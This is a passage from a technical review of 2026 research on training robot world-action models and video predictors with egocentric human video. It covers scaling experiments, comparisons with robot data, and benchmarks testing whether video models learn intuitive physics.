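A predicted video can look convincing and still be wrong about the object in the hand. To measure this, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues scored hands and handled objects separately in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026). They trained NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 video models on up to 30,000 hours of first-person video, with the wearer's recorded movements as actions. They tested the models on 150 clips of other people in other places. Each prediction began with one real frame and covered the next 1.6 seconds.

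Software outlined the hands and objects in the predicted and real videos, and the team used the Jaccard index to measure how well the outlines overlapped. Because of tracking errors, even a perfect prediction would score only about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects. The mid-sized model scored 0.527 for objects after 30,000 hours of training, with a drawing of the wearer's moving skeleton as an extra input. The team estimate from the shape of the learning curve that more video of the same kind would raise this only to about 0.565. The estimated limit for hands was about 0.80.

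Some of the gap may come from the score, which drops more for small objects than for large ones when both are misplaced by the same distance. A 5-pixel shift lowers the score to 0.85 for a square 60 pixels wide and to 0.60 for one 20 pixels wide. This can't explain the more obvious mistakes in the predicted videos, where a hand rises but the spoon it should be holding stays on the table, a rigid board stretches, a cucumber vanishes after a hand moves away, and a sheet of paper stays folded while the hands open it.

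With the skeleton drawing, 300 hours of video gave the same accuracy for hands as about 15,000 hours without it. Hand accuracy was therefore already close to its limit, and most of the remaining errors were in what the hands did to the objects. The team think that the usual gaps in video, such as hidden contacts and unknown friction, contribute to these errors.

A model four times as large raised the estimated limit for objects by only 0.034. The team also changed the training. They added extra noise to the moving regions near the hands, so that the model couldn't fill them in by copying nearby pixels, and gave more weight to errors in those regions. At 10,000 hours, these two changes raised the object score from 0.513 to 0.532. Adding noise to random regions instead had almost no effect.

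These errors also affect policy evaluation. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the mid-sized model on a simulated humanoid and had it predict the 1.6 seconds in which each attempt succeeded or failed. Without pretraining on human video, the model's predictions matched the simulator on whether the attempt succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Pretraining on 30,000 hours of human video raised this to 71 per cent, and adding the skeletons and the changed training raised it to 81 per cent. In some wrong predictions, a laptop stayed closed as the hand lifted its lid, or a can stayed in place after the fingers opened. A model that is wrong about one attempt in five could still rank policies correctly if its errors affect them all equally, but not if one policy attempts more difficult grips than another.

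### Whether a robot has to generate video

A world-action model (WAM) predicts the actions as well, so it needs no separate policy to propose them. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a WAM called DreamZero from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, they describe its prediction as a product of two parts:

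$$p(o_{\text{future}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell) = p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{future}})$$

The first part predicts future images *o* from past images and the instruction ℓ. The second predicts which actions *a* would produce those images. DreamZero learns both in one network and generates them together while the robot operates. After each chunk of movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so prediction errors in the video don't build up over a long task.

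DreamZero learned mainly from about 500 hours of varied teleoperation data. On ten tasks absent from that data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, it completed 39.5 per cent of the steps on average, compared with 16.3 per cent for the best VLA. Most of its failures began with a mistake in the video it predicted, which the robot then carried out.

The team also trained DreamZero on first-person human video, using only 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks. DreamZero learned to predict the video, without any action data. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent, with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points. The 16-point gain is only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be chance. Researchers now use larger collections of human video for WAMs, including the 50,000 hours prepared in *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues,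 2026).

Generating video is slow. A basic version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye, Ge and colleagues cut the time to 0.15 seconds on very powerful hardware, partly by generating the video in one step instead of many. The predicted images are still noisy after one step, so the researchers also trained the model to choose actions from noisy images. The one-step version scored 74 per cent at clearing a table, against 83 per cent for a version that took four steps and more than twice as long.

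In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot needs to generate video of the future before acting. Their model learns to predict both video and actions during training, but the part that produces actions can't see the future frames. When the robot is running, the model processes the current image once and outputs actions without generating video. On RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 91.8 per cent of attempts. A version that generated future video before acting scored 91.3 per cent, and one that never trained on video prediction scored 83.8 per cent. Training on video prediction evidently helped, even though generating video during the task did not improve the results.

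RoboTwin's test tasks were also in the training data. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (*iWAM*, November 2026) trained both designs themselves and tested them further from their training data. The table shows their success rates alongside the RoboTwin result.

| Test | Fast-WAM | Generates the future first |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| LIBERO, familiar simulated tasks | 97.6% | 98.5% |
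| LIBERO-PRO, the same tasks with changes | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| New simulated tasks, trained on DROID | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| New real tasks, trained on DROID | 13.3% | 80.0% |

On the new tasks, Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or stopped after missing a grasp. The underlying video generator could still predict sensible futures in the same rooms, so the actions weren't using what it had learned. More tuning might improve Fast-WAM's results on DROID, but the difference is too large to be chance.

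A robot may not need a finished video to get this benefit. Kapoor and colleagues train their model, iWAM, to extract useful features from a single pass through the video generator, before it has produced a clear picture. In simulation, iWAM came close to the success rate of full video generation with about a sixth of the delay. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) uses latent actions, which are compact codes for the coming changes, for the same purpose. Its model, LAWA, predicts these codes alongside the robot's commands and does substantially better than Fast-WAM.

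### Pixels, features or 3D motion

Li, Yin and colleagues tested what a WAM should predict when it learns from both human and robot data. They kept the main network and the data the same and compared three targets:

- **Pixels** are the future image in the compressed form that a video generator uses. It includes colours, textures and the appearance of the hand.
- **Learned features** come from DINOv2, an image encoder. They describe what is in each part of the future image and leave out much of the exact appearance.
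- **3D motion** records how far points in the scene will move, after software has removed the camera's own movement.

The correction for camera movement is much like the one for wrist labels but applies to points across the whole scene, so a bottle standing on the table has zero motion. A moving cup has the same motion whether a hand or a gripper carries it.

The robot had to place a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and pack groceries. Training used 300 to 360 robot demonstrations per task and about ten times as much human data from EgoVerse. Plain imitation of the human movements made the robot worse at the first two tasks than training on robot data alone. On the cup task in familiar surroundings, models that predicted pixels succeeded in 45 to 50 per cent of attempts, and models that predicted features or 3D motion succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent. Across the tasks, predicting features worked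 best with new objects and rooms, and predicting 3D motion worked best with familiar ones.

Head movement explains part of the difference. When a demonstrator matched the robot's viewpoint and grip, which kept the head still, the results improved for pixels and features but not for 3D motion, which already excluded the camera's movement. This makes it more likely that head movement interferes with latent actions, because *DreamDojo*'s decoder has to rebuild pixels.

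Predicting pixels also led to a mistake. A pretrained video generator fine-tuned only on robot data predicted that the grocery bag was already open, perhaps because bags in web images usually are, so the robot skipped opening it. Also training on the human video corrected this.

3D motion is harder to use with ordinary video. The EgoVerse demonstrators wore Aria glasses, which track the head with extra sensors. When Li, Yin and colleagues estimated the camera's movement from the images alone, the error over one second was 1.9 degrees in rotation and 1.8 cm in position. The head had moved only 2.5 cm on average, so in most of *Ego4D*, much of the wearer's movement would appear as movement of the scene.

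Training a model to predict learned features does not require camera tracking. *Ego Guidance* (November 2026) trained a VLA on robot recordings and on human video without action labels. One part of the network outputs robot actions, and another predicts the features of a single future frame. Human video trains only the feature predictor and the vision-language model that both parts share. Developers remove the feature predictor before the robot runs, so it adds no delay.

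On simulated tasks with changes in lighting, layout and camera noise, the model succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time when trained to predict features from the SigLIP 2 encoder, and 60.0 per cent when trained to predict compressed pixels. Predicting four future frames instead of one made almost no difference. Adding up to 1,500 hours of video from Open-AoE, another collection, steadily improved success on the changed tasks but barely affected it on the unchanged ones.

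The choice of *Ego4D* clips mattered even without hand tracking. A policy trained on robot data and the raw footage did worse than one trained on robot data alone. The team then kept only five-second clips with little camera movement, which left 48 per cent of the footage. Requiring at least one clearly visible hand reduced this to about 25 per cent. Adding the remaining 975 hours to the robot data produced a better policy than robot data alone.

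On a real two-armed robot, the model succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts across five tasks, compared with 22 for π0.5, which had trained on more robot data. Each model unscrewed a bottle cap only once in ten attempts. With changed lighting, backgrounds or nearby objects, the new model did better than π0.5 at moving a cucumber (22 of 30 attempts against 18) but worse at handing over a flower (4 against 10). The real-robot tests didn't include a version trained without human video, so they can't show how much the video helped.

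## What controlled experiments show about more human video

A robot may improve after training on more human video for reasons unrelated to the video, such as a larger model, a longer training run or better robot demonstrations. In 2026 several teams therefore kept the model and the final robot training the same and changed only the pretraining data. Human video usually helped, but how much depended heavily on the comparison.

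### Human video against robot recordings

In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained two copies of a world-action model, one on 5,000 hours of human video and the other on 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. Both copies started from Wan2.2, a general-purpose video generator, and learned actions expressed as the position of a gripper and how far it is open. The human video used pseudo-action labels in this format. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

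They scored each model by the error in its predicted actions on held-back robot recordings. Some recordings showed the 15 fine-tuning tasks with new objects, and others showed 25 tasks absent from fine-tuning. The table gives the lowest error each model reached. The first row is derived from the 35 and 24 per cent reductions the team reports for human video.

| Pretraining | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
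|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan2.2 | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video gave a 6 per cent lower error on familiar tasks and a 20 per cent lower error on new ones than pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. On new tasks, robot recordings were barely better than no pretraining, and adding more hours of them left the error near 0.025.

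The human video did contain more movement sequences per hour, about 45,000 in 100 hours against 8,000 for the robot recordings. But 5,000 hours of robot recordings contain about 400,000 sequences, nine times as many as 100 hours of human video. Those 100 hours still gave a lower error on new tasks, so the number of sequences can't explain that result. It might explain the small difference on familiar tasks. Logarithmic interpolation between the two human-video results gives an error of about 0.0072 for 1,000 hours, or 450,000 sequences, which is almost the same as the error for the robot recordings.

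The team's data selection is harder to discount. Ma and colleagues chose human clips from HumanNet for their variety of objects, skills and places, whereas the robot recordings came from the much smaller supply of existing datasets. The comparison is realistic for a laboratory that has to choose between the two today, but it doesn't show that human video is better training data than robot recordings when the scenes are equally varied. The team also kept the tested tasks out of the robot pretraining data but describes no such check for the human video, which may show people doing some of them.

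The paper's abstract reports that human pretraining lowered error by 24 per cent and raised success rates by 52.5 and 90 percentage points. All three figures are comparisons with plain Wan2.2, although the abstract's phrase "the same amount of pretraining data" suggests a comparison with robot pretraining. On a real two-armed robot, the human-pretrained model succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts with familiar objects and 90.0 per cent with new ones, against 40.0 and 0 per cent for Wan2.2. The tasks were placing a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. The team report no real-robot success rate for the robot-pretrained model.

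The same group compared success rates directly in *Open-HumanWAM*, though only in simulation. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 demonstrations of each of RoboTwin's 50 tasks, recorded in one plain setting. They then tested each one in 2,500 attempts in that setting, 2,500 with new backgrounds and table textures, and 2,500 that also changed the clutter, lighting and table height. With new backgrounds and textures, the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded in 52.3 per cent of attempts, and the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings in 45.6 per cent. With all the changes, the rates were 27.6 and 22.4 per cent. The standard error of these differences is at most 1.4 points, so chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain them, although a second training run might change them. When each model had only 100 hours of pretraining, the one trained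 on robot recordings did slightly better in both changed settings.

### Adding human video to the same robot data

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan and colleagues tested what human video adds to existing robot data. They kept about 350 hours of real and simulated robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1 per cent of their 1,850-hour pool (about 18 hours) to all of it. Human video always supplied three-quarters of the training examples, and training always took the same number of steps, so training on the smallest amount repeated the same 18 hours many times.

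Between the smallest and largest pools of human video, the error in predicted wrist position on held-out recordings from a real robot fell by 20.2 per cent for a VLA and 18.8 per cent for a WAM. On simulated robot data, it fell by 14.6 and 9.6 per cent respectively. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not consistently improve, perhaps because hand-tracking errors obscure such small movements. A robot trained this way might therefore reach a bottle cap more accurately but be no better at turning it.

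After fine-tuning, the VLA's success rate on 24 simulated household tasks rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent, and the WAM's from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{240}}\approx 4.5\ \text{points}$$

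The gains are only 1.2 and 1.3 times this error, so either could easily be chance. Pooling the two models gives a gain of 5.6 points, or 1.8 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The team would have needed about 620 attempts per rate for a 5.6-point gain in one model to reach two standard errors.

The WAM's improvement also depended on its video generator. When the team replaced a 14-billion-parameter generator with Wan2.2's 5-billion-parameter version, extra human video no longer reliably reduced the error. *Open-HumanWAM* uses the same 5-billion-parameter generator and improved steadily with more video, so a small generator doesn't always prevent improvement. But Ma and colleagues used up to 50,000 hours of video and grippers instead of five-fingered hands, which may be an easier setting.

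They also tested larger additions of human video on a real robot. They pretrained a goal-directed model on 14,618 hours of robot data, then on the same data plus 15,901 or 45,938 hours of human video. The robot received a photograph of the desired result and attempted 20 tasks for which it had no demonstrations, such as stacking bowls and ringing a bell. Its success rate rose from 20.0 to 26.0 and then 30.5 per cent. With 200 attempts per version, the total gain of 10.5 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors. Results for single tasks varied far more. For example, the robot lifted a block in eight of ten attempts without human video, seven with the smaller amount and three with the larger.

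Human clips made up about 76 per cent of the largest mixture. When the team instead drew equal numbers of human and robot examples, success rose from 19 to 27 per cent on the ten harder tasks but fell from 42 to 31 per cent on the ten easier ones, so the overall average dropped slightly, to 29.0 per cent. The team recommends keeping enough robot data in each batch because of the gain on the harder tasks.

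*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from JD.com's research arm, describes two similar experiments. Both were scored out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks. In the first, the only human data was the company's own collection of more than 20,000 hours, and robot data was added afterwards. Using the whole collection instead of a tenth of it raised the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in familiar conditions and from 37.6 to 60.2 in changed ones. In the second, the team kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video used to train the world model, up to 53,000 hours. Scores in changed conditions rose from 56.9 with a tenth of the video to 72.4 with all of it.

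The largest of these tests on real robots used NVIDIA's GR00T 2. According to 易, average progress across 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent when the human video in pretraining increased from none to the full set of roughly 403,000 hours. Average progress includes partly finished tasks.

### How many robot demonstrations it saves

Human video may also let a robot learn from fewer demonstrations. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 5 and 50 simulated demonstrations per task. With ten demonstrations, the success rate in the familiar setting was 34.5 per cent without human video, 44.2 per cent after pretraining on 500 hours of it and 50.1 per cent after 5,000 hours. With new backgrounds, the model pretrained on 5,000 hours did better after five demonstrations than the model without human video did after fifty.

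Robots trained with human video still need some robot data. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) taught a real two-armed robot to fold cloth. With 100 robot demonstrations and 500 matched human ones, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in familiar conditions, 60 per cent with new objects and 80 per cent in new scenes. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data wasn't enough. Success rates recovered to 80, 80 and 60 per cent when the team first trained the model on a broad mixture of human video and about 90 hours of recordings from other robot tasks. The round percentages suggest very few attempts in each condition, so the small differences among them mean little.

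GR00T 2 shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. On 50 tasks new to the target robot, 易 reports an average success rate of 40 per cent with no demonstrations and 95 per cent with five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record. It isn't clear how much of this performance comes from human video, because GR00T 2 also trained on teleoperation and handheld-gripper data.

### More hours or more variety

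As video collections grow, they usually add new tasks and places as well as hours. To separate the effect of this variety from the effect of hours, Ma and colleagues built two series of training sets from one 5,000-hour collection. In the first series, smaller sets covered fewer tasks and scenes, and the 100-hour set contained 62 tasks in 222 scenes. In the second, every set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, but smaller sets had fewer examples of each. For every tenfold increase in hours, success with new backgrounds rose 4.7 points more in the first series than in the second.

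The team concludes that laboratories should expand variety along with hours. But both series end with the same 5,000-hour set, so the first line is steeper because its small, narrow sets did worse. If the lines meet at 5,000 hours, the narrow 100-hour set was about 8 points behind the varied one. Variety clearly matters when video is scarce, but the team didn't train on a narrow 5,000-hour set, so we don't know whether it still matters at that size.

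Sun and colleagues found less benefit from adding unusual tasks. They tested their models on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots with separate tasks for generalisation, precision and long sequences of steps. Increasing the video of people doing the 500 most common tasks in their collection from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised success on the generalisation tasks from 5.0 to 7.8 per cent, and on the long tasks from 12.0 to 16.2 per cent. Expanding to 12,000 hours and 6,000 tasks brought no further gain. Success was 7.0 per cent on the generalisation tasks and 16.2 per cent on the long tasks, and it fell on the precision tasks. However, differences of a point or two between such low rates may not be reliable.

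These results are compatible with those from *Open-HumanWAM*. Going from 62 tasks to 2,288 probably adds many that robots are commonly asked to do, while going from 500 common tasks to 6,000 adds mostly rare ones, with about two hours of video each. Sun and colleagues recommend covering common tasks well before collecting many rare ones.

*EgoStudy* has the most dramatic result on variety, but that result is the least trustworthy. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of human sources with a similar amount of video from EgoDex alone, the wrist-position error became 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. They acknowledge that the difference reflects robot training as well as variety, because the mixture also retained robot demonstrations, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the EgoDex version as including robot data too. If it didn't, the missing robot data could account for most of the gap,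 because cutting the human video by 99 per cent while keeping the robot data fixed raised the error by no more than about a quarter.

### Preparing the same video better

Several experiments improved results without adding footage. Yuan and colleagues found that cutting recordings into complete actions gave lower robot errors than using whole recordings with detailed annotations. Detailed captions also did better than captions with one verb and one object. However, the team shortened the captions in both training and testing, so some of the difference may come from less informative test instructions.

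Datasets also measure the same movement along different axes. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours from four sources, one with the original action data and one with that data converted to a shared set of axes. The conversion raised the success rate with new backgrounds from 43.2 to 52.2 per cent. Based on the line they fitted to their main results, achieving the same gain by adding video would require nearly four times as much of it.

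Labels for hand movement made an even bigger difference in *Open-HumanWAM*. After 20,000 steps of pretraining on 1,000 hours of video, a model that learned only to predict future frames succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts with new backgrounds. A model that also learned to predict hand movements for half of the footage succeeded in 34.8 per cent.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, raised average success on RoboDojo from 3.2 to 9.5 per cent by pretraining on 15,000 hours of unlabelled video. Training on 12,000 hours with hand labels, plus 90 hours of robot data, gave only 6.4 per cent, and doing both in sequence gave 10.8. The two teams used different simulators and very different amounts of video, and Sun and colleagues didn't give their two kinds of training equal computing time. Labels may matter less once a model has trained on enough unlabelled video, but nobody has tested this on one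 benchmark with the same model.

Sun and colleagues also raised the video-pretrained model's success rate from 9.5 to 14.4 per cent by letting it use its predictions of the future when choosing actions. Xiaomi's robot model, trained on 100,000 hours of human video and 7,200 hours of robot data, scored 13.9 per cent on the same benchmark. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5 per cent, higher than both, but scored only 4.0 per cent on precision tasks, compared with 22.3 per cent for Sun and colleagues' model.

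Adding wrist cameras can undo some of the benefit of human video. Most human video is filmed only from the head, whereas robots often have cameras on their wrists. In one of Ma and colleagues' designs, adding wrist cameras during fine-tuning reduced success with new backgrounds from 46.1 to 34.1 per cent. In a design that generates the future video before choosing actions, success fell only from 62.0 to 59.5 per cent, and some extra training on human video with wrist cameras recovered most of that loss.

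### What another doubling buys

The results in the table come from different robots and measures, so the gains can't be ranked by size. The last column gives the alternative each team tested.

| Study | Human video, hours | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | 5,000 | Action error, new tasks | 20% lower | 5,000 hours of robot data |
| *HumanScale* | 5,000 | Real-robot success, new objects | 90.0% against 0% | No such pretraining |
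| *Open-HumanWAM* | 5,000 | Simulated success, new backgrounds | 52.3% against 45.6% | 5,000 hours of robot data |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 50,000 | Simulated success, new backgrounds | 73.2% against 49.1% | 100 hours of human video |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 45,938 | Real-robot success, no demonstrations | 30.5% against 20.0% | Same robot data alone |
| *EgoStudy* | 1,850 | Simulated success, VLA / WAM | 5.4 / 5.8 points higher | 1% of the human video |
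| *Ego4WAM* | 15,000 | Simulated success, RoboDojo | 9.5% against 3.2% | No human video |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | 53,000 | Real-robot score, changed conditions | 72.4 against 56.9 | 10% of the human video |
| GR00T 2 | 403,000 | Real-robot progress | 70% against 50% | No human video |

Several teams describe their results with a logarithmic law, as *EgoScale* did for prediction error. Ma and colleagues fit one to success itself. If *S* is the success rate in per cent and *H* the hours of human video, then

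$$S = a + b\log_{10}H, \qquad S(2H)-S(H)=b\log_{10}2\approx 0.30\,b$$

Each doubling of human video adds the same number of points. In the basic design, *b* is 15.88 with new backgrounds, so a doubling adds about 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 in the familiar setting. The stronger design, which generates the future first, rose from 49.1 per cent at 100 hours to 73.2 per cent at 50,000 hours with new backgrounds, an average of about 2.7 points per doubling over nearly nine doublings. In the familiar setting, it stayed between 87 and 89 per cent, about the same as with no human video.

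Each doubling takes twice as many extra hours as the last. At the current price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, going from 50,000 to 100,000 hours would cost 5 to 15 million yuan. Going from five to ten million hours would cost 500 million to 1.5 billion yuan for the same gain of 2.7 points. If the line held up to JD.com's target of ten million hours, success with new backgrounds would reach about 94 per cent, but like *EgoScale*'s line, it has to level off at some point.

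The law also means that the first hours of video help far more than later ones. In the stronger design, the first 100 hours raised success with new backgrounds from 29.2 to 49.1 per cent, almost as much as the next 49,900 hours did. In *HumanScale*, the first 100 hours reduced the error on new tasks by about 0.0034, and the next 4,900 reduced it by 0.0030.

Ma and colleagues increased computation along with video in these experiments. They used 512 examples per training step for 100 hours of video and 8,192 for 50,000 hours, so the run with the most video could process sixteen times as many examples. They kept computation lower for small collections because training on them for too long stopped helping or even did harm. They also tested models saved at several points in training and reported the best result for each setting, which is fairer to the small collections but slightly inflates all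 the success rates. Even with this selection, the slope reflects the combined effect of more video and more computation.

Each doubling of human video may not add the same gain, even within the range already tested. In the *JoyAI-RA 0.5* experiment with fixed robot data, scores in changed conditions rose by 10.8 points when the human video went from 10 to 25 per cent of the total, or 8.2 points per doubling. From 25 to 100 per cent, they rose by 4.7 points, or 2.4 per doubling. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* reports "no sign of plateauing" in its results, and the slowdown could be noise, because the experiment tested only three amounts of video, with ten attempts per task in changed conditions. But these scores are a poor basis for expecting the next doubling to help as much as the first.

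Dyna Robotics extended pretraining to one million hours with its model Dyna-2. According to Ma and colleagues, the company found a scaling law for errors in predicted robot actions, and robots also performed better after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues object that such curves combine the effect of more hours with that of everything else that changes as a collection grows, so developers can't use them to decide what to collect next. GR00T 2's results are even harder to extrapolate, because a gain measured from zero hours doesn't show how much doubling the hours would help.

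### When a lower error means more success

Prediction error is much easier to measure than success, so it would be a convenient way to choose between datasets. In *EgoStudy*, lower error went with higher success for both models at the three amounts of human video that Yuan and colleagues tested on the simulated robot. *HumanScale*'s ranking of human and robot data by prediction error also held when the team later measured success in simulation.

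In both cases, the error was measured on recordings of robots. Error on human recordings is a weaker guide, because a model can get better at predicting people without getting better at moving a gripper. The test recordings also have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Ma and colleagues found that the version of a model that succeeded most often in the familiar setting wasn't always the best with new backgrounds. A developer who chose a version by its error on recordings from the familiar setting could also miss the one that works best with new backgrounds.

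Averaging can also hide the moments that decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to reach and grip a bottle cap, and its predicted position is 1 cm off at every step. The mean squared error is 1. If more human video halves the error during the 95 steps of reaching but leaves it unchanged during the five steps of gripping, the average becomes

$$0.95\times 0.5^2+0.05\times 1^2\approx 0.29$$

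The error has fallen by 71 per cent, but the robot still misses the cap by a centimetre. This problem isn't just hypothetical, since *EgoStudy* reports that the wrist's position improved but the fingertips' didn't. Measuring the error separately around the moment of contact would be a better guide for tasks like this one, and developers could do this with existing robot recordings.

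## Whether watching can teach physics

People who disagree about whether a robot can learn physics from video often mean different abilities. One is predicting what normally happens, such as a cup falling after it slides off a table. Another is predicting the effects of the robot's own actions, such as whether the coffee it is carrying will spill if it walks faster. A third is controlling contact, such as gripping a cup firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and each of the main arguments against learning from video applies to only one of them.

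### Surprise at impossible events

Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists show them two matched events, one of them impossible, and measure which one they look at for longer. Researchers test video models in much the same way, with prediction error in place of looking time. In one clip a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in its twin the ball never reappears. If *E* is the model's average prediction error on a clip, its surprise score is

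$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

The model passes if *S* is positive, so guessing gives a score of 50 per cent.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. On the IntPhys benchmark, it picked out the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs, and on the benchmark's private test videos it did at least as well as people recruited online. It scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks. A model that predicts pixels and two large multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. All of these scores are somewhat inflated because the team used whichever number of past frames gave each model its best result.

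V-JEPA had learned some principles much better than others. On one benchmark, a smaller version scored 98 per cent at detecting objects that hung in the air without support, against 58 per cent for untrained networks. It did not reliably beat untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. If so, footage of hands at work, which is full of objects touching each other, might help.

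The team also trained a separate copy of the model on each of its three video sources. HowTo100M, a collection of web tutorials on tasks such as cooking, gave the best results. The copy trained on Kinetics scored above chance, and the one trained on Something-Something, which shows simple actions such as throwing an object, scored almost at chance. The number of hours made little difference. A copy trained on only 128 hours of the tutorials still scored over 70 per cent on every property the team considered.

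These successes look less secure on harder tests. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark that uses more complex scenes to test whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Most models scored about 50 per cent, while people scored nearly perfectly.

A high surprise score can also have the wrong cause. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In some clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether there was a platform or a hole, so the error tracked the ball's movement and not whether anything held it up. With a single cut-off for "impossible",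 the model was right 80.7 per cent of the time over the hole and 27.1 per cent on the platform. If the test had included only holes, V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to understand support quite well.

V-JEPA 2's features do contain some information about physics. When Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, it distinguished possible from impossible events in *IntPhys 2* scenes 58 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent with features from a pixel-predicting model. The effect is small, but it means the surprise score can underestimate what the model has learned as well as overestimate it.

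### A few millimetres past the edge

Researchers can test video generators more directly by having them continue a scene. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated continuations with real recordings of fluids, solid objects, light, magnetism and heat. It concludes that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but that much progress is still needed.

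Scoring videos one at a time can miss a model that produces the same convincing video for two scenes that should end differently. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of nearly identical starting images. A box sits a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table in one image, and a few millimetres past it in the other. The model has to get both outcomes right, which random guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time.

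The best of 11 video models averaged 18.3 per cent across real and simulated scenes, and none scored above 5.3 per cent on the simulated ones. The models included versions of Wan2.2 and Cosmos, the generators behind several of the robot models in earlier sections. A model can score below 25 per cent without having physics backwards, because generating the same outcome for both images scores zero and the team also counted unclear videos as wrong. But the models also did badly on a second test, in which the team moved objects by equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The models changed their predictions about as often on the steps that made no difference as on the one that did.

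The starting images contained enough information to predict the outcome correctly. A vision-language model, which predicted the outcome in words, changed its answer on 61 per cent of the steps that crossed the tipping point and only 15 per cent of the others. A coding agent that measured distances in the image located the tipping point almost exactly. The video generators could also draw the right ending when Luo and colleagues put it in the prompt, which raised the best model's score from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent.

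The training method is a more likely cause of this result than the lack of a body. A few millimetres of overhang change very few pixels, so training on an error that weights every pixel equally does little to make a model measure them. The result doesn't support the claim that a model needs a body to learn physics, because the vision-language model and the coding agent had no body either.

### Video from infants' heads

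Babies under a year old expect hidden objects to keep existing. If the first-person viewpoint is part of the reason, a model trained on what babies see should learn physics from relatively little video. Researchers can test this with two video collections. SAYCam has 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children for about two hours a week, and BabyView has 868 hours from 34 children.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on *IntPhys 2*, where it scored 50 per cent. A version that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of web tutorials scored 54 per cent, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52. People scored 96. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and recommend adding the child's own movements.

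This is the closest anyone had come to comparing viewpoints, but it doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint because the two small collections differ in size, as do the models. The amount of training differed far more. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from the released SAYCam model's records that the model had processed about 260 hours of clips, less than one pass through the collection. Garrido and colleagues trained their models on the equivalent of 30 years of video by going over the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, roughly a thousand times as much training as the SAYCam model received. The benchmark may also be too hard to reveal a difference between viewpoints, since V-JEPA 2 scored near chance too.

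Garrido and colleagues' comparison of video sources doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint either. Something-Something, which Su and colleagues class as egocentric, gave the worst results of the three sources, but it also differs from the tutorials in size and in the kinds of action it shows.

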